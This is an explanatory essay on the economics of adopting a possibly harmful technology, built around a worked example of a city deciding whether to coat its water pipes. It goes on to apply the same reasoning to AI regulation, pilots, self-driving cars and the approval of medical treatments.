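The last column allows for the delay and for the chance that a test raises an alarm. An alarm proves that the coating is harmful, so the city refuses it and gets nothing.

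At each point the city compares coating now with running one more test. A year's delay costs a tenth of the coating's value, or 1.9 − 5.7p. The test has a probability sp of catching a harmful coating and so avoiding a loss of 38, which is worth 34.2sp after discounting. Coating now is better when p is below 1.9/(5.7 + 34.2s), which is about 0.07 for a test that catches 60% of harmful coatings. Once p is below this cut-off, another clean result can only lower it further, so the city doesn't need to look more than one test ahead.

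Coating after one clean test costs the city £4.1 million more than waiting for the third. Coating after two, when the probability is 0.10, costs £0.6 million more.

If the test catches only 20% of harmful coatings, the cut-off rises to about 0.15. The city should accept a greater risk because waiting another year for poor evidence is less worthwhile. If the test catches nothing, the cut-off is one third, the ordinary break-even point.

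The city therefore loses value if it mistakes repeated tests for fresh evidence. If further tests can't find anything the first one missed, the city should coat after one clean result, when coating is worth 7.0. A city that wrongly treats the tests as independent will wait two more years before coating, which lowers the value to 5.7. It will also believe the probability of harm is 0.04 when it is still 0.21.

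### Adopt, reject or keep looking

Economists and operations researchers have studied firms that learn about a technology before adopting it. Jensen (1982), in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability*, models an innovation that is either profitable or unprofitable. The firm sees a free signal in each period, and favourable signals are more common if the innovation is profitable. Hoppe (2002), who surveys this research in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that the firm should wait until its confidence that the innovation is profitable reaches a certain level, then adopt immediately.

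For example, suppose that 60% of signals about profitable innovations are favourable, compared with 40% for unprofitable ones. A favourable signal multiplies the odds that the innovation is profitable by 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. A firm that starts at even odds and needs to be 80% confident will adopt once it has seen four more favourable signals than unfavourable ones. It will eventually adopt every profitable innovation, but also about 20% of the unprofitable ones, which reach the same lead by luck.

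In Jensen's model, the firm never rejects a technology outright, because waiting for more signals is free. In *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology* (McCardle, 1985), the firm pays for information, and the best policy has two thresholds. The firm adopts if its estimate of profitability rises above the upper threshold, rejects if it falls below the lower one, and keeps gathering information in between.

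If each test costs the city money and catches 60% of harmful coatings, the city also has two thresholds, here expressed as probabilities of harm.

| Price of each test (£ million) | Coat without further tests below | Refuse without further tests above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | never |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

At a price above about £6.8 million the city never tests, and the two thresholds meet at one third.

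McCardle points out that even a manager who follows the best policy will sometimes adopt unprofitable technologies and reject profitable ones. If each test costs £1 million, a city that starts with a 0.4 probability that the coating is harmful will apply it after two clean results, and nearly one in ten of the coatings it accepts on that evidence will be harmful. A city that starts at 0.85 will refuse the coating without testing, although 15% of such coatings are harmless.

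The city must also plan for a series of tests. If it valued each test as though it were the last, it would refuse to test any coating with a probability of harm above 0.52, because one clean result would not be reassuring enough to justify the cost of the test. Several clean results might be, so the right threshold is 0.81. Bregantini, Schmitt and Thijssen (2024), in *A Bayesian change-point detection approach to the economic evaluation of risky projects*, similarly criticize health economists for usually treating the next sample as the last when they calculate the value of information. They applied a sequential model to a recently approved health technology and found that it could lead to quicker decisions and higher payoffs.

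In McCardle's model, the two thresholds move closer together over time and converge on the cost of adoption, because each new report changes the firm's estimate less as reports accumulate. Suppose a firm estimates that a technology succeeds half the time. If it has no evidence and considers every success rate equally likely, one success raises the estimate to 0.67. If it has already seen nine successes and nine failures, another success raises it only to 0.52. A firm can therefore be right to keep gathering information this year but adopt next year at the same estimated profitability, because by then it has less left to learn.

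A single band of waiting between adoption and rejection depends on having only one source of information. Jensen (1988), in *Information Cost and Innovation Adoption Policies*, considers a manager who can wait for free information or pay for more. As the probability of success rises from 0 to 1, the best policy can run through five stages: wait, buy information, wait, buy information, adopt. So a manager who pays for a study, stops paying when the news improves, and then pays again may be following the best policy, even if this looks indecisive.

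### Which intuitions survive

McCardle used one number, the expected benefit of the technology, to summarise everything the firm believes. Ulu and Smith (2009), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, let the firm hold any pattern of beliefs about the benefit and receive almost any kind of signal, and they let the technology change over time.

In this general model, a lower adoption cost makes the buyer better off, makes adoption more attractive and leads the buyer to adopt sooner. Cheaper or better information also makes the buyer better off, but it makes waiting more attractive. Cheaper information can only raise the chance of adoption if the buyer would otherwise have rejected the technology at once, and can only lower it if the buyer would otherwise have adopted at once. Lippman and McCardle claimed in 1987 that more precise signals could make the buyer worse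 off, but Ulu and Smith traced this claim to an error in a formula.

A better technology can leave the buyer worse off. In one example, a buyer sees five reports on a product in each period. The product costs 0.5, and its true benefit, between 0 and 1, is also the chance that each report is positive. The buyer adopts if three or more reports are positive. A product worth 0.1 gets three or more less than 1% of the time, but a product worth 0.3 does so 16% of the time. Neither is worth buying, but the buyer is more likely to adopt the better one by mistake. The better one is also more likely to get exactly two positive reports, which leads the buyer to pay for more information.

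For the same reason, the intuitive results can fail even when the buyer's beliefs become more favourable in the ordinary sense of shifting some probability from lower benefits to higher ones. Moving probability from a benefit of 0.1 to one of 0.3, for example, replaces a product that is easy to reject with one that is harder to reject. Ulu and Smith show that the intuitive results return under a stricter definition of optimism. For any two possible benefits, the more optimistic buyer must give the higher one more weight relative to the lower one than the less optimistic buyer does. A more favourable signal must also always indicate a higher benefit.

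More uncertainty can also leave the buyer better or worse off. Spreading the possibilities toward the extremes helps if it turns a doubtful product into either an obviously good or an obviously bad one, but hurts if the new possibilities are harder to tell apart.

The buyer will almost certainly stop gathering information eventually if it costs something, but may never learn the truth. In Ulu and Smith's example, a rating system gives four stars to every product above a certain quality, so the buyer can't tell good products from excellent ones however many ratings they read. Similarly, the laboratory that never tests for one chemical can't learn about it by running more of the same tests, and the consequences are worse.

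### Volatile value and noisy evidence

In Dixit and Pindyck's investment models, more volatility makes a firm wait for a higher value before adopting. Thijssen and Bregantini (2017), in *Costly Sequential Experimentation and Project Valuation*, found what looks like the opposite: as evidence becomes more volatile, the decision maker should act on weaker evidence, whether to adopt or to give up.

One model describes a health system running a trial of a new treatment that may or may not be better than the existing one. In the main example, adopting the treatment is worth 40 if it is better and 20 if it is not, while staying with the existing one is worth 30, so the break-even probability is one half. The trial costs 3 a year, and future sums are discounted at 10% a year. The health system should adopt the treatment once it is about 79% sure that it is better, drop it once its confidence falls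 to 20%, and continue the trial in between. If the results become noisier, the two thresholds move closer together and the whole project loses value.

The two findings concern different kinds of volatility. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, the project's value changes over time, and larger changes make the option to wait more valuable. In the trial, the treatment's true value never changes. Noise only makes it harder to estimate, so the health system learns less from each month of the trial but pays the same for it. In both cases, waiting is worth more when the next period is likely to bring information that changes the choice.

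Thijssen and Bregantini found that noisier evidence can shorten or lengthen the expected time to a decision, because the health system needs less certainty but gains it more slowly. The city's free tests show both effects.

| Starting probability of harm | Clean tests needed if the test catches 60% | Clean tests needed if it catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 6 |

If the city starts with a 0.10 probability of harm, it is already below the weak test's cut-off of 0.15, so it coats at once instead of waiting a year. If it starts at 0.40, it needs six clean results from the weak test before it coats, because each one lowers the odds of harm by only a fifth.

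Late results have an effect similar to noise. Many health benefits take years to appear, and the health system pays for the trial in the meantime. A longer delay narrows the range of beliefs in which a trial is worthwhile. Thijssen and Bregantini show that it may even be best to decide immediately, whatever the health system believes.

### Waiting for a better version

So far the evidence has been about one fixed technology, but the technology can also improve while the buyer waits. In the first section, the city knew exactly how the coating would improve and when. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) studies a firm that knows neither when the next improvement will arrive nor how large it will be, and that can't undo its choice. The paper finds that the firm should adopt more slowly than it would under the ordinary rule of adopting whenever the expected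 value is positive.

Suppose the city knows that today's coating is harmless and worth 19. A manufacturer may bring out a better one, worth 28.5, but the city can coat only once. If the better version has a chance q of appearing each year, waiting a year is worth 0.9 × (19 + 9.5q). This is more than the 19 from coating now only if q is above about 22%.

Hearing no announcement is evidence too. Suppose the city thinks there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer is working on a better coating and that, if it is, it has a 50% chance of finishing in any given year. The chance of a better coating next year is 25%, and the city should wait. If none appears that year, the probability that the manufacturer is working on one falls to one third, as it would after a clean test with s = 0.5. The chance for the following year falls to 17%, so the city should stop waiting and use today's coating.

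Farzin and colleagues also considered a firm that can switch technologies several times, and concluded that the ordinary rule was correct for every switch except the last. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos (2015), in *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty*, report that Doraszelski found an error in this result in 2001. The firm should defer its earlier switches too. This makes sense if the number of switches is limited, because the firm uses one up each time it adopts.

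Doraszelski also argued that American steel firms may have been waiting to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, until it was advanced enough. According to Hoppe, inventors developed the furnace in 1949, but the first large American producer did not adopt it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of American steelmaking capacity by 1968 and 80% by 1980. These dates are consistent with Doraszelski's explanation, but they would look much the same if the firms had simply been slow.

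Buyers of phones and computers can usually upgrade, which should make them less worried about buying too early. But *Technology Adoption with Uncertain Future Costs and Quality* (Smith and Ulu, 2012) shows that the chance to upgrade can also be a reason to wait. In its example, a consumer owns a device that gives a benefit of 1 in each of three periods. A device that gives 2.8 per period costs 3 now. A device that gives 2 will be free next period, and one that gives 3 will be free in the last period.

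- If the consumer can buy only once, buying now is worth 3 × 2.8 − 3 = 5.4, and waiting for either free device is worth 5.
- If the consumer can upgrade, buying now and taking the last device is worth 2.8 − 3 + 2.8 + 3 = 5.6. Waiting and taking both free devices is worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

A consumer who can buy only once should buy now, but one who can upgrade should wait. The middle device is a useful stopgap only for someone who can replace it.

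Smith and Ulu find one simple rule for buyers who can upgrade, as long as buying costs something. These buyers should buy any version whose extra benefit in the first period covers its price, because they then enter the next period with a better device and no loss. The rule fails for people who can buy only once, because buying one version means giving up every later one.

An improvement in today's version can also persuade a buyer to wait, because a striking new release may be a sign that better ones will follow. For buyers who can't upgrade, Ulu and Smith rule this out only if the expected size of the next improvement doesn't grow with the quality of the current version. Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, however, cite a study in which uncertainty about future versions can hasten investment in the current one.

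### Reversing a decision, perhaps more than once

Suppose the laboratory keeps testing during the first year after the city coats its pipes, and the city can strip the coating at the end of that year if the test raises an alarm. If stripping is free, the highest probability of harm at which the city should coat rises from 0.07 to 0.098. After two clean tests the probability of harm is 0.096, so the city should coat a year earlier than if it could never remove the coating.

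The change is modest, and it disappears if stripping costs more than about £1.2 million. Stripping can't recover the loss of 20 in the first year, and the test would still miss 40% of harmful coatings. The option to reverse is worth much more if harm builds up slowly or the evidence arrives quickly.

Real tests also raise false alarms, so a single alarm rarely proves that a product is harmful. Suppose the test still catches 60% of harmful products but also flags 10% of harmless ones. A clean result then multiplies the odds of harm by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and an alarm multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Suppose also that, instead of a coating, the city is considering a protective chemical that it can add to the water one year at a time. The yearly gain and the possible damage are the same as before, and the city can start or stop for free. It should therefore use the chemical in any year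 when the probability of harm is below one third.

| Latest result | Probability of harm | Use the chemical this year? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.40 | No |
| Clean | 0.23 | Yes |
| Clean | 0.12 | Yes |
| Alarm | 0.44 | No |
| Clean | 0.26 | Yes |
| Clean | 0.14 | Yes |

The city changed its mind three times in five years, and each choice had the higher expected value on the evidence available that year. A critic could call the policy erratic, but keeping the chemical after the alarm to appear consistent would have lost £3.2 million on average.

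The order of the test results doesn't affect the city's final probability. If the alarm had come first, the probability would have risen to 0.8 and then fallen to 0.14 after four clean tests, the same as in the table. But the city would have started using the chemical only after the third clean test, and would never have needed to withdraw it. Two cities that get the same results in a different order can therefore have very different histories, even if both choose correctly.

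When reversal is expensive, the city should change course less often. Suppose ending use of the chemical costs £5 million, perhaps because of a contract, and only one year of use remains. After the alarm, continuing loses £3.2 million on average, which is less than the cost of stopping, so the city should continue. It should stop only if the probability of harm is above one half, while a city that isn't yet using the chemical should start only if the probability is below one third. If the probability is between one third and one half, the first city should continue and the second should not start, even if they have the same evidence.

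New England's officials were in this position when they kept vinyl-lined pipes that nobody who knew about the solvent would have laid.

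## When only use of the technology reveals its harms

A laboratory could run every test the city has considered so far without the city coating any pipes. This is outside learning, which relies on evidence that arrives without adoption. But suppose the coating passes every laboratory test and might still react with the old iron and acidic water under this city's streets. The city could find out only by using coated pipes in the ground. This is learning by use, which relies on evidence that appears only because the technology is in use.

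If the city can learn about the coating's harms only by using it, it learns nothing by leaving the pipes bare for a year, and at a 0.25 probability of harm, coating now is better than deferring. Economists disagree about whether AI's harms can be discovered only through use or also by waiting, and their advice on how fast to adopt it depends heavily on the answer.

### Harms that appear with time

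*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a "disaster". If so, the disaster arrives at a random date. From then on, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

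The date of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so each year without one is evidence that none is coming, even if nobody is using the technology. In the paper's illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

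A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster arriving now, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the lifetime loss if it can't. As time passes, the new technology becomes more productive relative to the old one and the chance of a disaster falls, so more sectors switch, beginning with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up later.

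The illustration assumes that the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, that half of the sectors using the new one could not switch back, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years. By the model's formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the new technology starts out no better than the old one.

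If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This surprising result comes from the 4% discount rate. A loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year for ever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500. Faster progress therefore greatly increases the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. It also makes the loss from delay small, because postponing a benefit that grows at 3.8% a year loses only 0.2% of its value per year.

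More than four-fifths of that 500 comes from damage over a hundred years away, so the result depends on growth rates that nobody could forecast. It also depends on the damage being large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster progress calls for faster adoption when the damage would be smaller than the sector's output. They say the inputs are hugely uncertain and ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution.

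Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Of their assumptions, this one matters most to the choice between waiting and adopting. They make it for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave the analysis of experiments in a few sectors to future work.

### Harms that appear with use

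Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning about a technology without deploying it "lab learning" and thinks it suits harms that work the same way inside and outside a laboratory. This is often true of drugs and building materials, but less true of AI when its effects depend on how people respond. Generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new, personalised ways to learn, so a short test could find the harm and miss the benefit. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the effects that are hard to assess without deployment.

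Gans's model has two periods, so the city's figures fit it directly. The planner chooses the share x of the economy that adopts in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out during that period is also x. Coating half the pipes in the first period gives the city an even chance of discovering any harm, and coating all of them makes discovery certain.

If the city can strip the coating at no cost after a year, coating everything now is again worth 9.25, made up of an expected 2.5 in the first year and 6.75 in the second, when the city keeps only a harmless coating. Writing b for the yearly gain, d for the damage and p for the probability of harm, the general value is:

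b − pd + 0.9(1 − p)b

This is positive as long as p is below 1.9b/(d + 0.9b), which is 19/39, or about 0.49. Without learning, the limit was one third. At a probability of 0.4, the city expects to lose 2 in the first year, but the chance of finding the coating harmless is worth 5.4, so coating now is worth 3.4.

Now suppose that the coating is permanent. If the city coats a share x this year and finds harm, it is stuck with that share but can leave the rest bare. If it finds nothing, it coats the rest next year. The value of this plan is:

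(x + 0.9)(b − pd) + 0.9p(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The part of the formula up to and including (b − pd) is what the city would get if it coated a share x now and everything else next year, whatever it learned. The rest is the value of the evidence. With probability px the harm shows up, and the city then avoids a net loss of d − b next year on the uncoated share, 1 − x. The evidence has no value if the city coats nothing, because it learns nothing, or if it coats everything, because it has no pipes left to spare.

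Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best share for the first year:

x = ½ + (b − pd) / (1.8p(d − b))

| Probability of harm | Best share to coat this year | Value of that plan | Value of coating everything now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 4.97 | 4.75 |
| 0.30 | 59% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.33 | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 44% | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0 | −3.8 |

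If the probability of harm is below about 0.21, the city should coat all its pipes. This cut-off is the same as when a laboratory promised an answer in a year, because the last uncoated street can wait for evidence from the rest of the city just as it could wait for the laboratory's result. Just below a probability of about 0.375, the city should still coat about 41% of its pipes, but above that it should coat none.

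Holding back 22% of the pipes at a probability of 0.25 gains the city only £0.22 million. The gain is larger when the probability is near one third, where coating half the pipes is worth £1.5 million and coating all or none of them is worth nothing.

The January 2024 draft gives different limits because of slips in the algebra, which don't affect the argument. A mistaken minus sign in the denominator raises the limit for a removable coating from 0.49 to 0.90. At 0.90 the city would lose 17 on average in the first year and gain 0.9 in the second. The draft's formula for the best share of a permanent coating gives 114% at a probability of 0.25, and the draft's upper limit of 0.42 is too high, because any coating loses money on average at that probability. In the version that Gans published in 2025, learning by use still generally favours faster adoption, and the case is stronger if adoption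 is reversible.

| Coating | Source of evidence | Best choice at 0.25 | Best choice at 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removable | Use | Coat everything (9.25) | Coat everything (3.4) |
| Removable | Laboratory | Coat everything (9.25) | Wait (5.4) |
| Permanent | Use | Coat 78% (4.97) | Refuse (0) |
| Permanent | Laboratory | Wait (6.75) | Wait (5.4) |

If the probability of harm is 0.25 and the city can strip its pipes, it doesn't matter whether evidence comes from a laboratory or from use, because coating pays for itself in the first year. The source of evidence does matter if the city is more pessimistic or the coating is permanent. With a permanent coating, a city that has a laboratory should wait whether the probability is 0.25 or 0.40, while a city that can learn only by use should coat most of its pipes at 0.25 and none at 0.40. Economic Policy's summary concludes that if we learn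 nothing from a pause, there is no option but to push forward "unless you are really worried". For this city, "really worried" means a probability of harm above 0.49 if it can strip the coating and above 0.375 if it can't.

### What a pilot reveals and what it misses

In Gans's model, coating half the pipes provides half as much evidence as coating them all. A pessimistic city with a removable coating should therefore coat all its pipes or none. At a probability of 0.4, coating half the pipes is worth 0.8 and coating them all is worth 3.4. Evidence often accumulates faster than in proportion to the number of pipes coated, and then a small trial is the best choice.

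*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the chance of learning something rises steeply with the first users and reaches certainty at some number of them, possibly well short of the whole population. If coating a fifth of the city is enough to reveal any harm, and the probability of harm is 0.4, a removable pilot costs an expected 0.4 in the first year and is worth 5.4 − 0.4 = 5.0. For the permanent coating, where the probability of harm is 0.25, a pilot on 5% of the pipes that was certain to reveal any harm would be worth 6.65, nearly as much as the laboratory's free answer, which is worth 6.75.

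Under this assumption, Guerreiro and colleagues find that whenever a full release looks too risky, some test is worth running, because the first few users provide so much evidence at so little risk. They acknowledge that this holds only if a test has no fixed cost. As a recent example of such a test, they cite the AI company Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026 to learn about its risks before releasing it more widely.

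A pilot's results are much less useful if the harm is rare. Suppose the coating would make one person in 10,000 ill each year, and that the same illness already affects one person in 1,000 each year. A pilot district of 10,000 people would have about 10 cases a year without the coating and 11 with it. The number of cases ordinarily varies by about 3 from year to year, so nobody would notice the extra one. In a city of a million people, full adoption would raise the number of cases from about 1,000 to 1,100, far more than the ordinary variation of about 32. That would reveal the harm clearly, but only after the coating had made about 100 people ill.

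Slow harms are just as hard to detect. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by treating the short-run harm as the long-run harm plus a random error, so some uncertainty about the long-run harm remains however large the test is. They point out that if this uncertainty is large, a developer may be right to withdraw a product even when its expected harm is fairly small.

Other harms appear only when a technology is widely used. One farmer who puts antibiotics in animal feed contributes little to bacterial resistance, but a whole industry doing so might contribute a lot. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models evidence that depends on both the scale of a technology and the time that has passed. In the model, even the combined evidence from a large, short trial and a small, long one can miss a side effect that a large, long deployment would reveal.

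A pilot that applies the permanent coating to 5% of the city's pipes is better than coating them all at once only if it has more than about a 56% chance of detecting a harm that exists. If the probability of harm is 0.10, even a pilot certain to detect any harm is worth 8.4, while coating everything now is worth 13.3, because the pilot delays a gain that the city will very probably want.

Pilots can also be worthwhile without revealing any harm. In a model by Tewari, who works for an AI investment firm, a pilot builds a company's skills, such as preparing data and evaluating results, and beats waiting only when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. In one illustrative example, the pilot costs 0.12 and raises the company's capability from 0.8 to 1.2. If the best available AI is likely to improve by 80%, these skills are worth about 0.24 in all, or 0.22 more than the value of waiting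 alone. In that case, the pilot is the best choice for a company whose early system would miss most later improvements.

If it is likely to improve by only 40%, the skills add about 0.02, and the company should skip the pilot. Tewari treats the amount learned as known in advance, but a real company could only guess it.

### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case in which regulators have had to decide how much to learn on public roads. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, compared allowing consumers to use automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier adoption saved more lives over the long term under every combination of conditions they explored. It could prevent thousands more deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of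 thousands more over 30.

Some of that gain comes from replacing human drivers sooner with automated cars that drive slightly better. The rest comes from learning by use, because cars that reach the road earlier also improve earlier in the model used in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*.

The comparison assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. But *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) reports that RAND had also found that nobody could prove this beforehand by test driving, which would take decades or longer. American drivers cause roughly one death per 90 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, a fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. RAND's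 estimate therefore measures the lives lost by waiting for near-perfect cars, but it is no guide to regulating cars that might be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous.

Injuries provide evidence much sooner than deaths. American crashes caused about 2.4 million injuries and 35,000 deaths in 2015, or nearly 70 injuries for every death, so showing that a fleet injures fewer people takes a small fraction of the mileage needed to show that it kills fewer. By late 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This is strong evidence about injuries, but at the national average human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths over that distance, so it is still weak evidence about deaths.

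It doesn't test RAND's estimate directly, because the operators followed neither of the two policies. They began with trained drivers behind the wheel and then expanded from one area to another, which is closer to a series of pilots. Learning by use also works better for cars than for pipes, because crashes are visible at once and an operator can correct the software or park the fleet.

### Whether the learning would happen

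Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to release products and learn. The value of 9.25 for a removable coating also depends on learning from use, and it assumes that somebody notices the harm and that the city then strips the pipes. If m is the chance that both happen, coating now is worth 4.75 + 4.5m.

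| Chance that harm leads to removal | Value of coating now at 0.25 | Highest probability of harm at which to coat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 7.45 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 9.25 | 0.49 |

If the city has a 60% chance of noticing the harm and a 50% chance of then acting on it, the chance m that it does both is 0.3, which removes most of the extra expected loss it could accept when adopting. A city could raise m by measuring the water before and after coating, deciding in advance which result would lead to removal, and setting aside money for the removal.

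New England's lined pipes show how low m can be. Years of use revealed no harm until somebody tested the water, and even then officials left most of the pipe in the ground.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends making it easier to withdraw a technology. It favours small experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. The paper also favours funding several designs of a technology at once, because a regulator can hardly withdraw the only one that works. It warns that measures to reduce damage make learning less valuable. If a filter halved the coating's damage to 15 a year, being able to find out that the coating is harmful and strip it would save the city 1.1 instead of 4.5.

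The people who decide may also not be the people who suffer the harm. Suppose the water authority keeps the whole gain of 10 a year but pays only a quarter of the damage, with residents bearing the rest. Even a harmful coating then costs the authority 7.5 a year and earns it 10, so it would coat the pipes at any probability of harm and leave them coated after learning that the coating was harmful. Learning by use would be worthless to the authority because no result would change its decision.

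Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar result for AI developers. In their model, developers ignore most of the harm to other people and are more optimistic than the rest of society, so they run larger tests than would be best for society and sometimes keep products on the market that they should withdraw.

One remedy is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that it works if the developer and society hold the same beliefs about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic, because the developer then expects to pay less than society thinks it will. For example, a contractor who was liable for all the damage but put the probability of harm at 0.1 would use the permanent coating on every pipe, while a city that put it at 0.25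 would want to hold back 22% of the pipes.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that a regulator decide whether a product needs a limited test, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Financial regulators already do something similar. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

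A limited test still puts particular people at risk. If the permanent coating proved harmful, a pilot on 5% of the pipes would do about £2.9 million of damage over two years to the district where it took place. The city could afford to compensate the residents, since the pilot is worth £6.65 million on average, but money doesn't fully make up for illness, and residents may reasonably want a say before the pilot starts.

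Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a limit on how fast a firm can expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They assume the firm knows at least as much as the regulator but gives more weight to gains, or less to harms, than society does. The limit follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the firm can always go more slowly. If a firm this keen to expand slows down voluntarily, it has seen or expects something worrying, and society would want it to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is.

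For the permanent coating, such a rule could let the contractor coat up to 78% of the pipes this year, and the rest next year if no harm has appeared. The 78% limit comes from the regulator's estimate of 0.25. A regulator who accepted the contractor's estimate of 0.1 would let the contractor coat all of the pipes this year.

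## When adoption stops further research: new medical treatments

Adopting a technology can also stop evidence from arriving. Suppose the city is again considering the protective chemical, which it can start or stop adding to the water for free, but the probability of harm is now 0.25. A laboratory is comparing a few treated streets with the rest of the city and will know next year whether the chemical is harmful. If the city treats all its water now, no untreated streets remain for comparison, and the study ends.

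As with the permanent coating, waiting for the study's results is worth £6.75 million and going ahead now is worth £4.75 million. The city can stop using the chemical at any time, but without the study it won't learn whether it should.

Medicine is the best-documented example of this problem, because health economists calculate the uncertainty about new treatments and public bodies publish their reasons for approving or refusing them.

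### What a gain in health is worth

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. A treatment's cost-effectiveness ratio is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it brings, both compared with current treatment. *Dangerous omissions* (Griffin, Claxton and colleagues, 2011) uses a ratio of £25,000 per QALY in an illustration based on ovarian cancer drugs. Its figures imply that each patient gains about 0.19 QALYs, or ten weeks of full health, for an extra £4,800.

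A health service with a fixed budget has to take that £4,800 from other patients' care. The threshold is the spending that would have bought those patients one QALY. At a threshold of £30,000, they lose 0.16 QALYs, so the drug brings a net gain of about 0.03 QALYs. At £25,000, the drug's gain and the other patients' loss cancel out. In general, the net health benefit is Q − C/λ, where Q is the QALYs gained, C the extra cost and λ the threshold.

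Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued in *The Irrelevance of Inference* (1999) that a health service should approve any treatment with a positive expected net benefit and judge separately whether more research is worth its cost. A committee that insists on statistical significance first will leave patients on the option that is worse on average. Griffin (2010) explains in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* that the approved treatment may turn out to be the wrong one, but any other choice has lower expected health. On this view, uncertainty still matters because it determines how much further research is worth.

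### When approval ends the trial

Claxton's separation works if the health service can reverse its decision at no cost and approval has no effect on research. Griffin, Claxton and two colleagues doubt the second condition. Once a health service pays for a drug, the maker has less reason to run another trial. Doctors may think it unethical to give some patients the older treatment, and patients have little reason to enrol when they can get the drug anyway. Many approval bodies can't order research themselves, so they control only the approval decision.

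Griffin and colleagues argue from incentives that adopting a treatment can stop further research, but they do not measure how often this happens. Trials can also continue in countries that haven't approved the drug, although Griffin notes that the results may be less useful at home because patients and health systems differ.

If approval does threaten a trial, the gain from early access must exceed the value of the evidence that later patients lose. In symbols, the health service should approve the drug if:

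G × (N₁ + (1 − r) × N₂) ≥ (r − a) × V × N₂

- G is the expected net gain per patient from the drug, on present evidence.
- V is the value of perfect information per patient.
- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of patients treated before and after the trial would report, with future patients discounted.
- r is the chance that the trial takes place if the health service refuses the drug, and a is the chance if it approves.

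The left-hand side is the gain from early access to the better option. It goes to patients treated before the trial results are available, and also to later patients if there would have been no trial anyway. The right-hand side is the value of the lost evidence. If approval has no effect on the trial, a equals r, so the right-hand side is zero and Claxton's original rule is correct.

Griffin and colleagues consider a case in which the ovarian cancer trial would certainly report in two years if the health service refused the drug, and would certainly not take place if it approved the drug. They find that the health service should approve the drug only if its threshold is at least about £39,000 per QALY, although the drug costs £25,000 per QALY. At a threshold of £25,000, early access brings no net gain, so approval would lose up to 1,879 QALYs, worth £47 million.

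At a threshold of £30,000, G and V are almost equal, at 0.032 and 0.033 QALYs per patient. So if the trial is certain to take place, the decision depends on whether more patients need treatment before or after its results arrive. Griffin and colleagues would approve the drug if the results were four and a half years away. The case for approval is also stronger if the trial is less likely to take place.

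| Years until the trial would report | Chance of a trial above which the drug should wait |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | Approve even if the trial is certain |

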